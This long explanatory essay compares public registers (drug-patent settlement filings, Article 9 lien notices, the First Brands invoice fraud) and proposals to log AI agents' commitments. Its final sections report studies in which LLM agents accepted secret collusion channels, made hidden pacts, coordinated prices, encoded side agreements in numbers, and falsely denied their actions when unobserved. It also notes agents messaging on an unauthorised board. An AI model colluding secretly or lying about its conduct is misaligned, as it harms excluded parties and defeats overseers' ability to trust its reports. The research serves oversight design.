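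Under the earlier condition, G > pF + L, neither filing nor the court rulings would have done much alone. Filing brought p, the chance of discovery, close to one for anything in the filed text. But while courts allowed the payments, F was almost nothing, and officials could only count them. The rulings made F substantial, but without filing, p would have depended on leaks and lawsuits. Filing has been required ever since the Actavis ruling in 2013, so nobody can say how many payments would have continued in secret without it.

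The number of patent settlements between drug companies rose from 145 in the year of the ruling to 232 three years later, although the companies had predicted that antitrust scrutiny would discourage them from settling. The prediction could be checked only because the register also included unobjectionable settlements.

### New forms of payment

Payments may continue in other forms even when the count is near zero. In the 1990s they were mostly cash, but companies later turned to exclusive licences, supply deals and promises about authorized generics, which are the patent holder's own drug sold without its brand name. The first generic company to challenge a patent can gain 180 days free from other generic rivals, but the patent holder can still sell an authorized generic during that time. A promise not to do so can be worth more to the challenger than cash. IPWatchdog's *In FY 2012, Branded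 Drug Firms Increased the Use of Pay-for-Delay Settlements* (2013) notes that nearly half of the 40 suspect deals of 2012 may have included such a promise. By 2016 only one settlement explicitly included one, according to the FTC's *Overview of Agreements Filed in FY 2016*.

Since then the wording has become more complicated. Some agreements reduce the generic company's royalties if the patent holder launches an authorized generic, which discourages a launch without forbidding it. Others limit how much the generic company may sell. A company that may supply only a tenth of the market has no reason to cut its price, because it cannot serve the customers it would win. It can therefore charge nearly as much as the patent holder. The FTC's *Reverse Payments* (2025) counted 23 agreements with such limits between fiscal 2018 and 2021. Staff put these terms in a separate category called "possible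 compensation" because the text alone does not show whether they are payments. In 2021 that category held 17 settlements, none of which is counted in the last column of the table because of these terms.

Because officials read the contracts, they could notice each new form and start counting it, often within a few years. British ministers could not count exchanges of price information, because nobody had to file them. Congress also extended the rule in October 2018 to any agreement that the same companies make within 30 days of a settlement. A company must now file a consulting contract signed the following week, even if it says the contract is unrelated to the settlement.

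The public learns about these changes slowly. The FTC published its reports for fiscal 2018 to 2021 together in January 2025. Courts are still deciding which terms count as payment. On 29 September 2026 a federal judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit in which hospitals and insurers claim that patent settlements kept the price of the cancer drug Revlimid high. The opinion, *In re Revlimid & Thalomid Purchaser Antitrust Litigation* (2026), treats the higher prices that a settlement lets a generic company charge as a form of payment. At this stage the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

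### The Plavix side agreement

The best-documented case of a promise left out of a filed settlement concerns Plavix, a blood thinner that earned billions of dollars a year. Bristol-Myers Squibb sold it in the United States under a patent due to expire in November 2011, which a Canadian company, Apotex, was challenging. A 2003 FTC order resulting from the Schein payment also barred Bristol from giving a challenger anything of value for staying off the market unless the agency first advised that the deal raised no concerns.

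According to the FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties* (2009), Bristol submitted a settlement on 30 March 2006 under which Apotex would wait until September 2011 to sell its version, and Bristol would not launch an authorized generic for six months after that. FTC staff objected to Bristol's promise, and Bristol withdrew its submission. At a meeting on 12 May, a senior Bristol executive led Apotex to believe that the company would keep the promise anyway. On 30 May Bristol filed a revised settlement that omitted the promise.

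Apotex had to file the settlement too. Its copy arrived on 5 June with a cover letter in which Apotex said that Bristol had made oral representations that were not in the text. Three days later FTC staff asked Bristol to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it had made no such promise. Bristol did so on 12 June, and in July Apotex submitted a sworn declaration to the contrary. The FTC then opened an investigation and alerted the Justice Department, which convened a grand jury.

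In June 2007 Bristol pleaded guilty to two counts of making false statements and paid a $1 million fine. In March 2009 it agreed to pay a $2.1 million civil penalty in the first case the FTC had brought under the filing rule. The FTC described this as the most the law allowed, which is consistent with Bristol having broken both the order and the filing rule for 94 days, at up to $11,000 a day each. In a settlement held by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2020), the company also acknowledged making incomplete and false statements to the states.

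The oral promise was vague. According to Trade Regulation Talk (2007), a legal blog, the executive had said he expected to oppose an authorized generic and had implied that the chief executive agreed with him. Bristol accepted responsibility for his conduct but denied that any "side agreement" existed. A contract lawyer might have sided with Bristol, but the filing rule would have been easy to evade if companies had to report only promises they considered binding. Investigators would also have struggled to prove such a hint without a witness from the other company.

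### What a counterparty's report adds

If both parties to an agreement file accounts of it, the registrar can compare them, which the UN Secretariat cannot do when it registers a treaty based on one government's account.

A counterparty's filing duty also makes it riskier to hide a term. In the worked example near the start, a party gained 100 by concealment and faced a 5% chance of discovery, so deterring it required a fine of 2,000. If there is also an independent 30% chance that the other party will report the term, the chance of discovery rises to 33.5% and a fine of 300 is enough. Each party knows that the other risks a penalty for an incomplete filing, so neither can be sure that the other will stay silent.

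The fines alone probably would not have deterred Bristol from concealment. They came to about $3 million, which Plavix earned in a few hours. Bristol lost far more because the settlement failed. State attorneys general, whose approval earlier orders also required, rejected it, and Apotex began selling its generic in August 2006. A judge stopped the sales three weeks later, but Apotex had already shipped months of supply. Bristol's board dismissed the chief executive that September.

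Apotex had its own reasons for being candid. The settlement capped the damages Apotex would owe if regulators blocked the deal and it went on to sell the drug, which left it in a strong position if the deal collapsed. Putting the oral promise on file with the government also created evidence that Apotex could use if Bristol broke it. Apotex eventually sought $3.4 billion from Bristol, claiming that the false certification had ruined the settlement, according to Pink Sheet's *Bristol Pleads Guilty To Criminal Charges To Settle DoJ Investigation Over Plavix*. These incentives did not make Apotex's report false, but a registrar has to investigate such a report before believing it.

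The FTC's request also mattered because signing the certificate exposed Bristol to prosecution for the denial itself. Until then, Bristol could have called the missing promise an oversight or a misunderstanding.

In the example of the supplier that promises its March output to two buyers, requiring the buyers to file would help a great deal. Buyers A and B each want the delivery, so each would file its contract, and a registrar would see that the two conflict even if the supplier filed neither. The side agreement is harder to catch, because B benefits from having first call on everything and will not report it, and A cannot report a message it has never seen.

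## Public notices of secured loans

American lenders have filed millions of notices of their claims in public registers, although no agency checks whether they do so. Most of these notices concern secured loans, in which the borrower promises the lender certain property, called collateral, if it fails to repay. A bakery might borrow $100,000 against its ovens and go on using them. A second lender who visits the bakery sees the ovens but not the existing claim on them. Lawyers call such a hidden claim a secret lien. The supplier's double promise of its March output poses the same problem.

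### Twyne's sheep

The English Court of Star Chamber dealt with an early example in Twyne's Case in 1601. Pierce, a Hampshire farmer, owed Twyne £400 and another creditor £200. While the other creditor was suing him, Pierce secretly signed over all his goods, worth about £300, to Twyne to settle the debt. But he kept the goods, sold some of them, and sheared the sheep and marked them as his own. When the sheriff came to collect for the other creditor, Twyne's men resisted by force. The court held that the transfer was fraudulent, although Pierce really did owe Twyne the money. It reached this conclusion partly because the transfer was secret and Pierce had gone on behaving like the owner.

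A lender could avoid the problem by taking the goods away, as a pawnbroker does, but farmers need their animals and printers need their presses. In the nineteenth century several American states, and the British Parliament in 1854, let borrowers keep the goods if the lender filed the loan document where others could read it. By the middle of the twentieth century American states had separate rules for several types of secured loan. Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states began to adopt in the 1950s, replaced them with a single system based on a short notice.

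### What a notice contains

The notice is called a financing statement. It must name the borrower and the lender and indicate the collateral, according to the New York State Senate's *Contents of Financing Statement*. The collateral can be indicated as broadly as "all assets", according to comments published by the Maine Legislature. The lender usually files the notice online, for a small fee, in the state where the borrowing company is incorporated. It can file before lending any money if the borrower agrees.

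Lenders don't have to state the loan's amount, interest rate or repayment date, or show that the loan exists or that the borrower owns the collateral. A reader who finds a notice covering the bakery's ovens learns only that someone may have a claim on them. CALI's *Perfecting an Article 9 Security Interest*, a law-school text, explains that the notice is meant to prompt further inquiry, and that readers have to get the details through the borrower. The bakery can ask its lender for a statement of what it still owes and show it to the second lender. If the bakery refuses, the second lender can decline to lend. This system keeps the loan's terms from competitors, unlike full publication.

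A notice lasts five years, and the lender can renew it only during the last six months. If the lender doesn't renew in time, it loses its place to competing lenders, as though it had never filed. The time limit clears out old notices, which lenders have little reason to remove. For most business loans, the lender has to cancel a notice after repayment only if the borrower demands it, and borrowers often don't. The register therefore holds many notices for repaid debts, whereas the treaty and lobbying registers mostly have too few entries.

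A lender might try to avoid filing by calling its loan a lease, because the owner of leased equipment doesn't have to file a notice. Suppose a company "leases" a machine for its whole working life, cannot cancel, and can then buy it for $1. A court would treat the deal as a secured loan, and the lender would lose its priority if it had not filed. Cautious leasing companies therefore file notices even for genuine leases. Article 9 also covers most sales of unpaid invoices, as well as loans against them, because outsiders can't easily tell a sale from a loan.

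### Who gets paid first

A claim is "perfected" when the lender has taken the steps that make it effective against most outsiders. For loans secured by equipment, this normally means filing a notice. The Arizona Legislature's *Priorities among conflicting security interests in and agricultural liens on same collateral* ranks perfected claims by the date of filing or perfection, whichever came first, and puts them ahead of unperfected ones. Other states share these rules.

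Suppose a company owns equipment worth $9 million. In January it borrows $10 million against the equipment from a lender that does not file a notice. In June it borrows $8 million against the same equipment from another lender, which searches the register, finds no notice and files its own. The company then defaults, and the equipment sells for $9 million.

| | Company owes | Receives if the January lender did not file | Receives if it filed in January |
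|---|---|---|---|
| January lender | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| June lender | $8 million | $8 million | $0 |

The January lender loses $8 million because it did not file. If it had filed, the June lender would have found the notice and probably refused to lend. The June lender wins even if it knew about the January loan some other way. This seems unfair, but it saves courts from deciding what each lender knew and when.

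In bankruptcy the January lender does even worse. A bankruptcy trustee collects the company's property for its creditors, and a business-law textbook from Lumen Learning notes that no unperfected claim can prevail against the trustee. Because the January lender had not perfected its claim when the case began, the trustee would take the last $1 million and share it among all the unsecured creditors, including that lender.

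The loss would be large even without the June loan. Suppose the company owes the January lender $10 million and other creditors $20 million, and its only asset is the equipment. If the January lender had filed a notice, it would take the whole $9 million. Otherwise, it would share that money with the other creditors and receive 30 cents on the dollar, or $3 million.

Filing just before a bankruptcy seldom helps a lender. If the lender files more than 30 days after making the loan, and the company goes bankrupt within 90 days of the filing, the bankruptcy trustee can usually cancel the lender's claim on the collateral. By contrast, Qatar registered its agreement with Bahrain just before it sued, and the timing did not hurt its case.

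### Why lenders file

Article 9 imposes no fine on a lender that fails to file, so F in the earlier condition, G > pF + L, is zero. In the example, L is $8 million, and the lender can avoid that loss by paying a small fee and spending a few minutes on the filing. The lender controls the filing and would bear the loss, so nobody has to prompt it to file, and the State Department's problem with other agencies doesn't arise.

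The threat of losing legal effect did little to deter secret alliances under the League of Nations, because allies did not expect to need a court. A lender, by contrast, takes collateral because the borrower may become unable to pay everyone, and the law then decides who gets the property. By that point the borrower's goodwill helps little, since a bankrupt company cannot choose which lender to pay.

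Later lenders also have a reason to read the register, because an earlier notice would give another lender priority over them for repayment. Lumen Learning says the code "creates a race of diligence among competitors". Few other registers have readers who could lose money by not checking them.

People search for notices by the borrower's name, so a small mistake in the name can make a notice ineffective. In a 2006 Kansas case, a dealer that had financed a tractor for Rodger House filed its notice under "Roger House". A bank that later lent against House's equipment won priority over the dealer because a search under the correct name did not find the notice.

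If exclusive promises of output ranked in the same way as secured loans, Buyer A would file at once, and Buyer B's agent would search the filings before relying on the same promise. Neither buyer would then need to trust the supplier, but the parties to the secret side agreement would still not file it.

### The notice that General Motors cancelled

In October 2008 General Motors was paying off a property financing of about $300 million, in which JPMorgan Chase acted for the lenders. The company's law firm had to prepare cancellations of the notices for that deal. A search found three notices naming JPMorgan. Two belonged to the deal, but the third was the main notice for a separate loan of about $1.5 billion, for which JPMorgan also acted. The law firm listed all three for cancellation. General Motors, JPMorgan and JPMorgan's lawyers had the chance to check the drafts, and nobody noticed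 the mistake.

General Motors filed for bankruptcy in June 2009. The lenders on the $1.5 billion loan were repaid early in the case, on condition that other creditors could still challenge their claim. A committee of unsecured creditors then sued to get the money back, arguing that the lenders had no perfected claim on most of the collateral. JPMorgan replied that it had never meant to cancel the notice. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court decided that a cancellation is effective if the lender authorized the filing, even if it did not understand what the filing would do. In January 2015 the federal appeals court in New York held that JPMorgan had authorized the filing.

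The lenders kept their claim to some of the collateral, because separate notices in county land records still covered equipment attached to buildings. The parties argued for years over which machines this included, and in 2019 the lenders agreed to pay back $231 million.

The ruling could benefit people who had never searched the register, because no creditor had to show that the cancellation had misled it. But if lenders could revive a cancelled notice by proving that they had not meant to cancel it, nobody searching the register could rely on a cancellation. The filing office could not have caught the mistake, because notices leave out the amount of the loan and nothing on the form showed that one of the three notices protected $1.5 billion.

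### Invoices sold more than once

First Brands, an American maker of car parts such as Fram filters and Trico wipers, filed for bankruptcy on 28 September 2025. It reported annual sales of about $5 billion but had $12 million in its corporate bank accounts and owed more than $9 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud*. Much of its money came from factoring, in which a company sells its unpaid invoices to a financier for cash. If a shop owed First Brands $1 million for filters, due in three months, a financier might pay First Brands $950,000 now and collect the $1 million later.

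An indictment unsealed on 29 January 2026 accuses the founder of First Brands, Patrick James, and his brother Edward of having staff submit fake and inflated invoices and sell some invoices more than once. Prosecutors also allege that companies James owned borrowed against inventory that First Brands had already pledged to its main lenders. Both brothers have pleaded not guilty. Another former executive, Peter Brumbergs, pleaded guilty and told a judge that he had inflated invoices and pledged the same collateral more than once, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Executive Brumbergs Detailed Fraud in Guilty Plea* (2026).

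First Brands owed factors an estimated $2.3 billion when it went bankrupt. Advisers brought in to run the company could not match about $2.5 billion of factored invoices to actual sales, according to a legal blog's summary, *First Brands Seeks Court Approval for Reconciliation Procedures*. Some of those invoices may turn out to be for real sales that were poorly recorded.

Factors do file notices, and a search could have shown that several of them were buying invoices from First Brands companies, but not whether two had bought the same invoice. If one factor's notice covers "invoices sold to factor X" and another's covers "invoices sold to factor Y", the notices look compatible even if First Brands sold invoice number 1001 to both. The factor that filed first would normally have the better claim to that invoice, so the ranking rules could settle the dispute afterwards. But if First Brands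 invented the invoice, neither factor gets anything from it.

Lenders also could not have used the notices to add up the company's debts. The National Law Review's *First Brands After Conversion* lists about $6.1 billion of ordinary debt, $2.3 billion borrowed through separate companies, $2.3 billion of factoring and $800 million owed in supplier financing. These categories overlap, and no single document reconciled them. According to Business Law Today's *First Brands*, companies can keep some factoring off their balance sheets if they have no duty to buy back unpaid invoices. The company's accounts were therefore an incomplete guide too.

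### Evolution's notice

On 29 May 2026 the bankruptcy court in Texas ruled on a notice that covered less than the lender, an investment firm called Evolution, wanted. Evolution had agreed in 2023 to buy invoices from several First Brands subsidiaries. The contract also gave it a claim on the invoices it did not buy, as security for what the subsidiaries owed it. But in its notice Evolution mentioned only invoices "transferred or purported to be transferred" to it, which it called "Purchased Receivables", and labelled the parties as seller and buyer.

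The court held that a careful reader would have taken this to cover only the invoices Evolution had bought. Evolution argued that the contract gave the phrase a wider meaning, but the court replied that outsiders should not need to see a private contract to find out what a notice covers. Evolution's claim to about $60.5 million of other invoices therefore ranked behind the claims of the lenders who had financed the company during its bankruptcy, according to King & Spalding's *Summary Judgment in Receivables Perfection Dispute* (2026). Evolution could probably have avoided this by writing "all receivables" on the form.

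The ruling shows that courts enforce the notice rules strictly, even against a lender that did file. The court did not address whether the invoices were genuine.

### The Cardone car parts

Two sets of lenders are fighting over car parts held by Cardone, a First Brands subsidiary. Aequum Capital lent $43.8 million to Broad Street Financial, an affiliate outside the main group. Aequum says First Brands sold the parts to Broad Street, which pledged them as collateral. The main lenders, represented by Bank of America among others, say the sale never took place and the parts never left Cardone's books.

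On 17 June 2026 Judge Christopher Lopez barred Aequum from handing the sale proceeds, about $20 million, to its investors until the court decides whose claim ranks first. Wolfe and Legge report in *Court Grants Prepetition Lenders' Preliminary Injunction Against SPV Lender Aequum* that he had seen no board resolution or ledger entry recording a transfer from Cardone to Broad Street. Almost all the money from the loan had gone to another company controlled by Patrick James. First Brands had admitted in May that it "did not have an interest in the goods it purported to sell", according to the financial news service Octus. The judge did not decide who owned the parts, and Bank of America's lawyer said that Aequum had done nothing wrong.

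Registers index notices by borrower, so a lender searching under Cardone would not have found Aequum's notice, which would have been under Broad Street's name. Aequum could have searched under Cardone and found the main lenders' notices, assuming they had filed there. But Aequum argues that the loan contracts released the main lenders' claims automatically when the parts were sold. No notice could have confirmed that, because it depended on private contracts and on whether the sale had happened.

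Lenders to First Brands did search for liens. BCR Publishing's *First Brands’ Evidentiary Record Cataloged, Documents Revealed* lists a lien search among the exhibits from a July 2026 court hearing, along with filed notices, certificates and legal opinions. The article, written by a consultant who sells checks of this kind, notes that a search returns public filings but does not establish who owns the property.

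### What could have caught the fraud

The court has not ruled on the alleged fraud. On 24 August 2026 Judge Lopez rejected the company's plan to repay creditors out of lawsuits against former insiders and others, citing the plan's finances and procedure. On 1 September he converted the case into a liquidation under a trustee. A court-appointed examiner had issued an interim report in April but ran out of money before finishing, and the judge refused to give him more.

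The report describes "widespread fraud" against the factors, according to Global Trade Review's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes “critical” to First Brands alleged fraud*. First Brands gave the factors spreadsheets of invoice data, which the factors typically did not check against the invoices. First Brands also collected customers' payments and passed the money on, so it could repay one factor with cash from new factoring. In many European programmes, banks took invoice data directly from the company's accounting system. European teams at Citi and BBVA turned First Brands down after concerns about its information. The examiner got much of this from First Brands executives, who had some reason to stress the lenders' carelessness. James calls the report one-sided.

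The National Law Review recommends that lenders confirm invoices with the customers who supposedly owe the money and give each asset a unique number that works across lenders. Checking with customers could expose an invoice for a sale that never happened, and shared numbers could expose an invoice sold twice if First Brands had to use the same number each time.

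## Proposals to log commitments made by AI agents

After First Brands collapsed, some advisers suggested giving each invoice a number that works across lenders. This would be easier if software made the deals. A supplier's agent could enter each promise in a shared log before sending it, and a buyer's agent could look it up within a second. Researchers and companies published several designs for such logs in 2025 and 2026. Most are descriptions or laboratory prototypes, and none of those discussed here came with results from trade between independent companies.

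The law does not yet require a log of AI agents' commitments. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically, but *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the Act does not specify a log of an agent's sessions. A company could probably comply with a private record that its counterparties never see. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tamper-evident records. It makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that assigns work among agents, responsible for keeping the records coherent across organisations. Two companies whose agents deal directly with each other may have no such operator.

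### Policies declared in advance

*From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* describes TrustTrack, a system in which an agent signs a machine-readable policy before it starts work. The policy sets out what the agent may do, such as which data it may use, and on whose authority it acts. The system stores a fingerprint of the policy on a blockchain. The fingerprint is a short string of characters computed from the policy, and it changes if anyone alters a single word, so nobody can pass off a different policy as the original. As the agent works, it signs a record of each action with the time and a reference to the policy, and the system can store fingerprints of these records too.

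The company running the agent supplies all of this. Outsiders can check that the signatures are genuine and that the logged actions fit the policy, but not that the log contains every action. For example, an agent whose policy forbids promising more than its supplier can deliver could break that rule and still appear to comply by logging its promise to buyer A and leaving out the one to buyer B. Muyang Li, who designed TrustTrack, calls it a "vision proposal and protocol blueprint" and illustrates it with possible uses in drug research and legal work.

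### Contracts that software can read

Other designs record individual deals. In *Agent TCP/IP*, Muttoni and Zhao (2025) propose one for agents that sell data and other intellectual property. Both work at the Story Foundation, whose blockchain the design uses, so they have an interest in its adoption. For example, a buyer's agent asks for training data, and the seller's agent replies with licence terms in standard fields such as price, duration and the right to resell. The buyer's agent accepts by creating a token on the blockchain that contains the terms, and the seller's agent verifies the token before delivering the data. The agents can also record their drafts, so that neither side can later deny what it offered.

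Here the buyer has a strong reason to make the entry, because it gets nothing otherwise. But if the seller's agent decides that the content isn't intellectual property, it sends the content without a contract or an entry. Muttoni and Zhao published only an outline of the program, in which a placeholder for that decision always treats the content as intellectual property.

Talea, the design by Eberhardt and Habiba, comes closer to preventing the supplier's double promise. Each company's agents can negotiate, but only a separate program called a gateway can commit the company. When the buyer accepts an offer, its gateway records the fingerprint of the exact version accepted, so a compliance check on Monday's offer cannot pass for a check on Tuesday's revision. The seller's gateway then confirms the deal only if

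already allocated + newly promised ≤ total available

If the supplier will make 1,000 components in March and has allocated all of them to buyer A, an order from buyer B for another 1,000 fails this test. The gateway has to check and allocate in a single step, because if it checked both orders before allocating either, both would pass.

Eberhardt and Habiba ran the messaging part of Talea in a sandbox but only specified the gateways. They also explored a simplified model of two deals competing for the same resources. With all the rules in place, the three versions of the model had 448, 448 and 576 reachable states, none of which broke the rules. When they removed the inventory check, overbooking became possible.

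Each company runs its own gateway, and Eberhardt and Habiba acknowledge that nothing stops a company from signing false statements. Talea would therefore protect an honest supplier from its own agent's mistakes, but it would do much less for buyer A if the supplier wanted to sell its output twice. Some hardware and cryptographic methods can prove that the gateway ran the agreed program, and buyer A could ask for such proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains the limit of these proofs with a weather report. A proof can show that the report came from a particular website, but not that it was raining. Similarly, a proof could show that a stock figure came from the supplier's database, but not what was in the warehouse.

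A log entry also does not show whether the agent kept its promise. *RAILS* (2026) proposes a contract format that specifies in advance how the system will choose the verifiers who judge this. It argues that existing tools for agents' identity, messaging and payment all assume that somebody else has made that judgment. The format could help settle disputes over logged promises.

### Money behind the record

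The design with the most test results covers the damage an agent does, not the promises it makes. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, built a system called Recourse for agents that change other people's databases and cloud services. Before an agent acts, its operator locks up a bond and registers a contract stating what the agent may touch, how to undo the action, what evidence counts and how much the operator will pay if something goes wrong. Recourse rejects the action if the contract is incomplete or if the bond would not cover all open claims plus the new one.

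The researchers deployed Recourse on a public test blockchain and tested it with database, code and cloud tools in local sandboxes. In the database tests, uncompensated harm was 49.8% lower than in a system that relied on permissions and local repairs (95% confidence interval ±12.6 percentage points). An ordinary escrow account held by one company reduced uncompensated harm by the same amount. The blockchain only removed the need to trust that company with the money and the records.

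A bond could support a promise too, since the injured buyer could be paid even if the agent's operator had disappeared. It would still need someone to notice the breach. In Recourse, a claim goes through unless a watcher disputes it, and the watcher has to put up money as well. Suppose the watcher wins 100 if the claim is false, loses 100 if it is true, and spends 10 on checking. If p is the probability that the claim is false, disputing it pays when

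100p − 100(1 − p) − 10 > 0

which means that p must be above 55%. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that false claims can get through on small or obscure matters, where nobody has enough reason to look.

### Agents with registered owners

Other proposals register agents and the people responsible for them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national registry of "A-corps", legal entities through which agents would act. The registry would list each entity's owners and its management's public keys, which a counterparty could use to verify a signature in milliseconds, much as a bank looks up a company before lending to it. As with a lobbying register, the counterparty could learn who it was dealing with, but not what that agent had promised others. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a blockchain system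 that admits only registered agents and also logs the tasks they carry out.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called AULA, in which both sides report on each deal. Its registry ties each AI system to an identified legal person. Anyone can confirm that the tie exists, but the registrar keeps the person's identity confidential, and the agent discloses it to those it deals with. After an interaction, each side submits a signed statement of the contract version it applied and the result. AULA compares the two statements with each other and with the version sealed in the registry. If they differ, or if one is still missing after a grace period, AULA records the discrepancy against the principals of both parties. Selected high-stakes events cannot go ahead until the required parties approve them.

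This resembles the rule under which Apotex exposed Bristol-Myers Squibb's missing promise. Under both, there is nothing to compare if neither side submits a statement. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions and plan to test parts of the design in simulation. They also invite governments and companies to commercial discussions, so they have an interest in the design's success.

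### What browsers refuse

Web browsers dealt with a similar problem of missing entries. Browsers use certificates to check that they have reached the real website, and companies called certificate authorities issue them. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, created a false certificate for Google, which someone used to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Authorities did not have to publish the certificates they issued, so Google could not have found the false one by searching.

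Certificate authorities now submit certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed receipt. Since 2018, Chrome and Safari have rejected new certificates that come without receipts. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never ordered. The browser does not have to judge whether a certificate is legitimate. A forger must either log the forged certificate, where the victim can find it, or use one that most browsers reject.

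The equivalent for agents would be a buyer's agent that ignores any promise without a receipt from the log. This would work well against a supplier that promises two buyers the exclusive right to its March output. Each buyer's agent would ask for a receipt, so the supplier would have to log both promises, and anyone able to compare the two entries could see the conflict.

Having agents refuse unlogged promises, as browsers refuse unlogged certificates, would not stop a secret side agreement that gives buyer B priority over buyer A. A browser acts for the person a false certificate would deceive, but the agent that receives the secret promise acts for B, who gains from it. Buyer A, who stands to lose, is not part of the conversation. Someone else would have to refuse, such as a payment provider that won't transfer money for an unlogged deal. But if B pays nothing for its priority beyond the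 price in the filed contract, the provider has no unlogged payment to refuse.

Requiring receipts in browsers also took only a few decisions, because a handful of companies make nearly all browsers. Reid and colleagues sort agent systems by how much governance the parties share, which largely determines who could require receipts from AI agents. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can require them on its own. Companies that share a marketplace can agree to exclude agents without receipts, much as the European Commission refuses meetings with unregistered lobbyists. The open internet has no central authority, and a seller that insists on receipts may lose orders to one that doesn't. Developers of popular agent software could make it check for receipts by default, but a company that wanted an unlogged deal could turn the check off.

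### Undisclosed arrangements between agents

Most of the evidence that agents would make such deals comes from experiments. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026), groups of four agents played two games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and state what the cards are, and only the next player may challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players pick apples and share the work of cleaning a river. The researchers offered an agent a private message channel or strategic hints, and told it that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. An agent that accepted chose a partner, who also had to agree. Either could refuse without penalty.

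Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. Both still refused the private channel when the researchers removed only the statement that it was unfair. When the researchers also removed the adversarial language, making the description neutral, Claude accepted the channel every time and Qwen accepted it 58% of the time. Adding an ethical warning cut acceptance among the larger models to 16% or less. Acceptance therefore depended heavily on how the offer described the tool, and a company proposing a side deal is unlikely to call it unfair.

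Four smaller models then played with the tools. They sent 1,869 private messages in Liar's Bar, and about 74% contained a pact not to challenge the partner, a commitment that harms people who don't know about it. The partners' challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game.

Zeng and Rudzicz also tested whether newer models would admit to accepting a secret tool. They took 114 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5 had accepted one, and asked the agent to report on each case under four conditions. The agent denied its recorded acceptance in 72 of the 456 reports. Going by the published rates, 70 of those denials came when the agent had been told that the observer would see only its report, and two came when the observer could check the record.

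| What the observer could see | Reports | False denials | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report only | 228 | 70 | 31% |
| The record of acceptance | 228 | 2 | 1% |

Claude Sonnet 5 made 50 of the denials, and Claude Opus 5 made none. Sonnet 5 also denied accepting harmless tools in some of the control tests, so its denials may not always have been attempts to hide an unfair advantage.

The difference between the rows suggests that a checkable record makes agents' reports more accurate. But the experimenters kept that record themselves, and it was complete. If an agent leaves a deal out of a commercial log, anyone who asks about the deal has to rely on the agent's account, like the observer who sees only the report.

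*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied agents selling in a simulated market. The agents coordinated their prices more when they could message each other, and GPT-4.1 coordinated more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Simulated oversight by a regulator reduced the coordination, but urgent pressure could sustain it. Sellers that coordinated more often earned less. The condition for concealment given earlier, G > pF + L, applies to a party that weighs gains against losses, so penalties may do little to deter agents that collude even when it lowers their earnings. Their principals would have to prevent the collusion directly.

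These are games and simulations, and the researchers supplied the secret channel in the Liar's Bar and Cleanup tests. Outside such games, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's test agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board.

### Volume and speed

The number of notifications overwhelmed European officials because people had to read them. Software can store and search far more entries. A log can also combine the fingerprints of entries in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint represents the whole batch. In a batch of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, an agent needs only 20 other fingerprints to prove that its own entry is included. TrustTrack could use this method because writing every action to a blockchain separately would be slow and expensive.

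People may still have to review the conflicts that software finds. If 1,000 agents each make 100 promises an hour, the log receives 2.4 million a day. If software flags one in a thousand as a possible conflict and a reviewer can settle 20 a day, the log would need 120 reviewers. It would therefore have to let the two companies involved settle most conflicts themselves, or concentrate on promises where a mistake would be expensive.

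If the log publishes new entries in hourly batches, the supplier's agent can also make both promises between updates, before either buyer can find the other's. Website certificate logs can take up to a day to show a new certificate, but a website owner who finds a forgery the next day can still have it cancelled. Buyer B, by contrast, may have turned away other suppliers before it finds the conflicting promise. Ranking promises by time of entry, as American law ranks notices of secured loans, would help only if the log fixed the order before either buyer relied on its promise.

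### Vague assurances

A language model can write a commitment that is easy to log and check, such as "500 units by 31 March", or one that is hard to log and check, such as "We'll look after you first". *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a market in which agents can be paid only for tasks whose terms a machine can verify. Disputes would be simpler, but vague assurances like the second, which are the most likely to contradict a filed contract, would stay in ordinary conversation and go unlogged.

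Software could instead read the conversations. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) used a language model to decide whether a transcript showed a two-sided arrangement. The model could answer yes only if it quoted one participant's commitment and the other's agreement word for word, so that a person could check its decision against the text. An auditor could apply the same test to messages between a supplier's agent and a buyer's. The test could miss a one-sided hint like the one Bristol's executive gave Apotex, and the auditor would need access to the messages.

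Exact terms can also carry a hidden meaning. Eberhardt and Habiba describe an agent that asks a hotel for 20 or 21 rooms depending on a secret fact. Either request passes every check on its form, and the hotel learns the secret from the number. Two agents with a prearranged code could hide a side agreement in a logged contract in the same way.

### Disposable identities and unauthorised promises

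The people who run a register of company lobbyists can assume that the same person will still exist next year, but an AI agent may exist for ten minutes, and its operator can start another under a new name. The *Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* design registers a fingerprint of each agent's underlying model, and any change to the model cancels the agent's certificate. A buyer can use this to check whether a tested agent has changed, but the fingerprint cannot distinguish between two companies that use the same model.

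AULA deals with this better because it traces agents to their owners. When an agent creates another agent, the registry enters the new one under its creator, so a buyer could trace a promise to a company even if the agent that made it no longer existed. The new agent can never have more authority than its creator, and if the owner cancels the first agent's authority, every agent below it loses authority too. But a supplier could register its agents to an affiliate with no assets, much as First Brands' founder allegedly used companies outside the main group to borrow.

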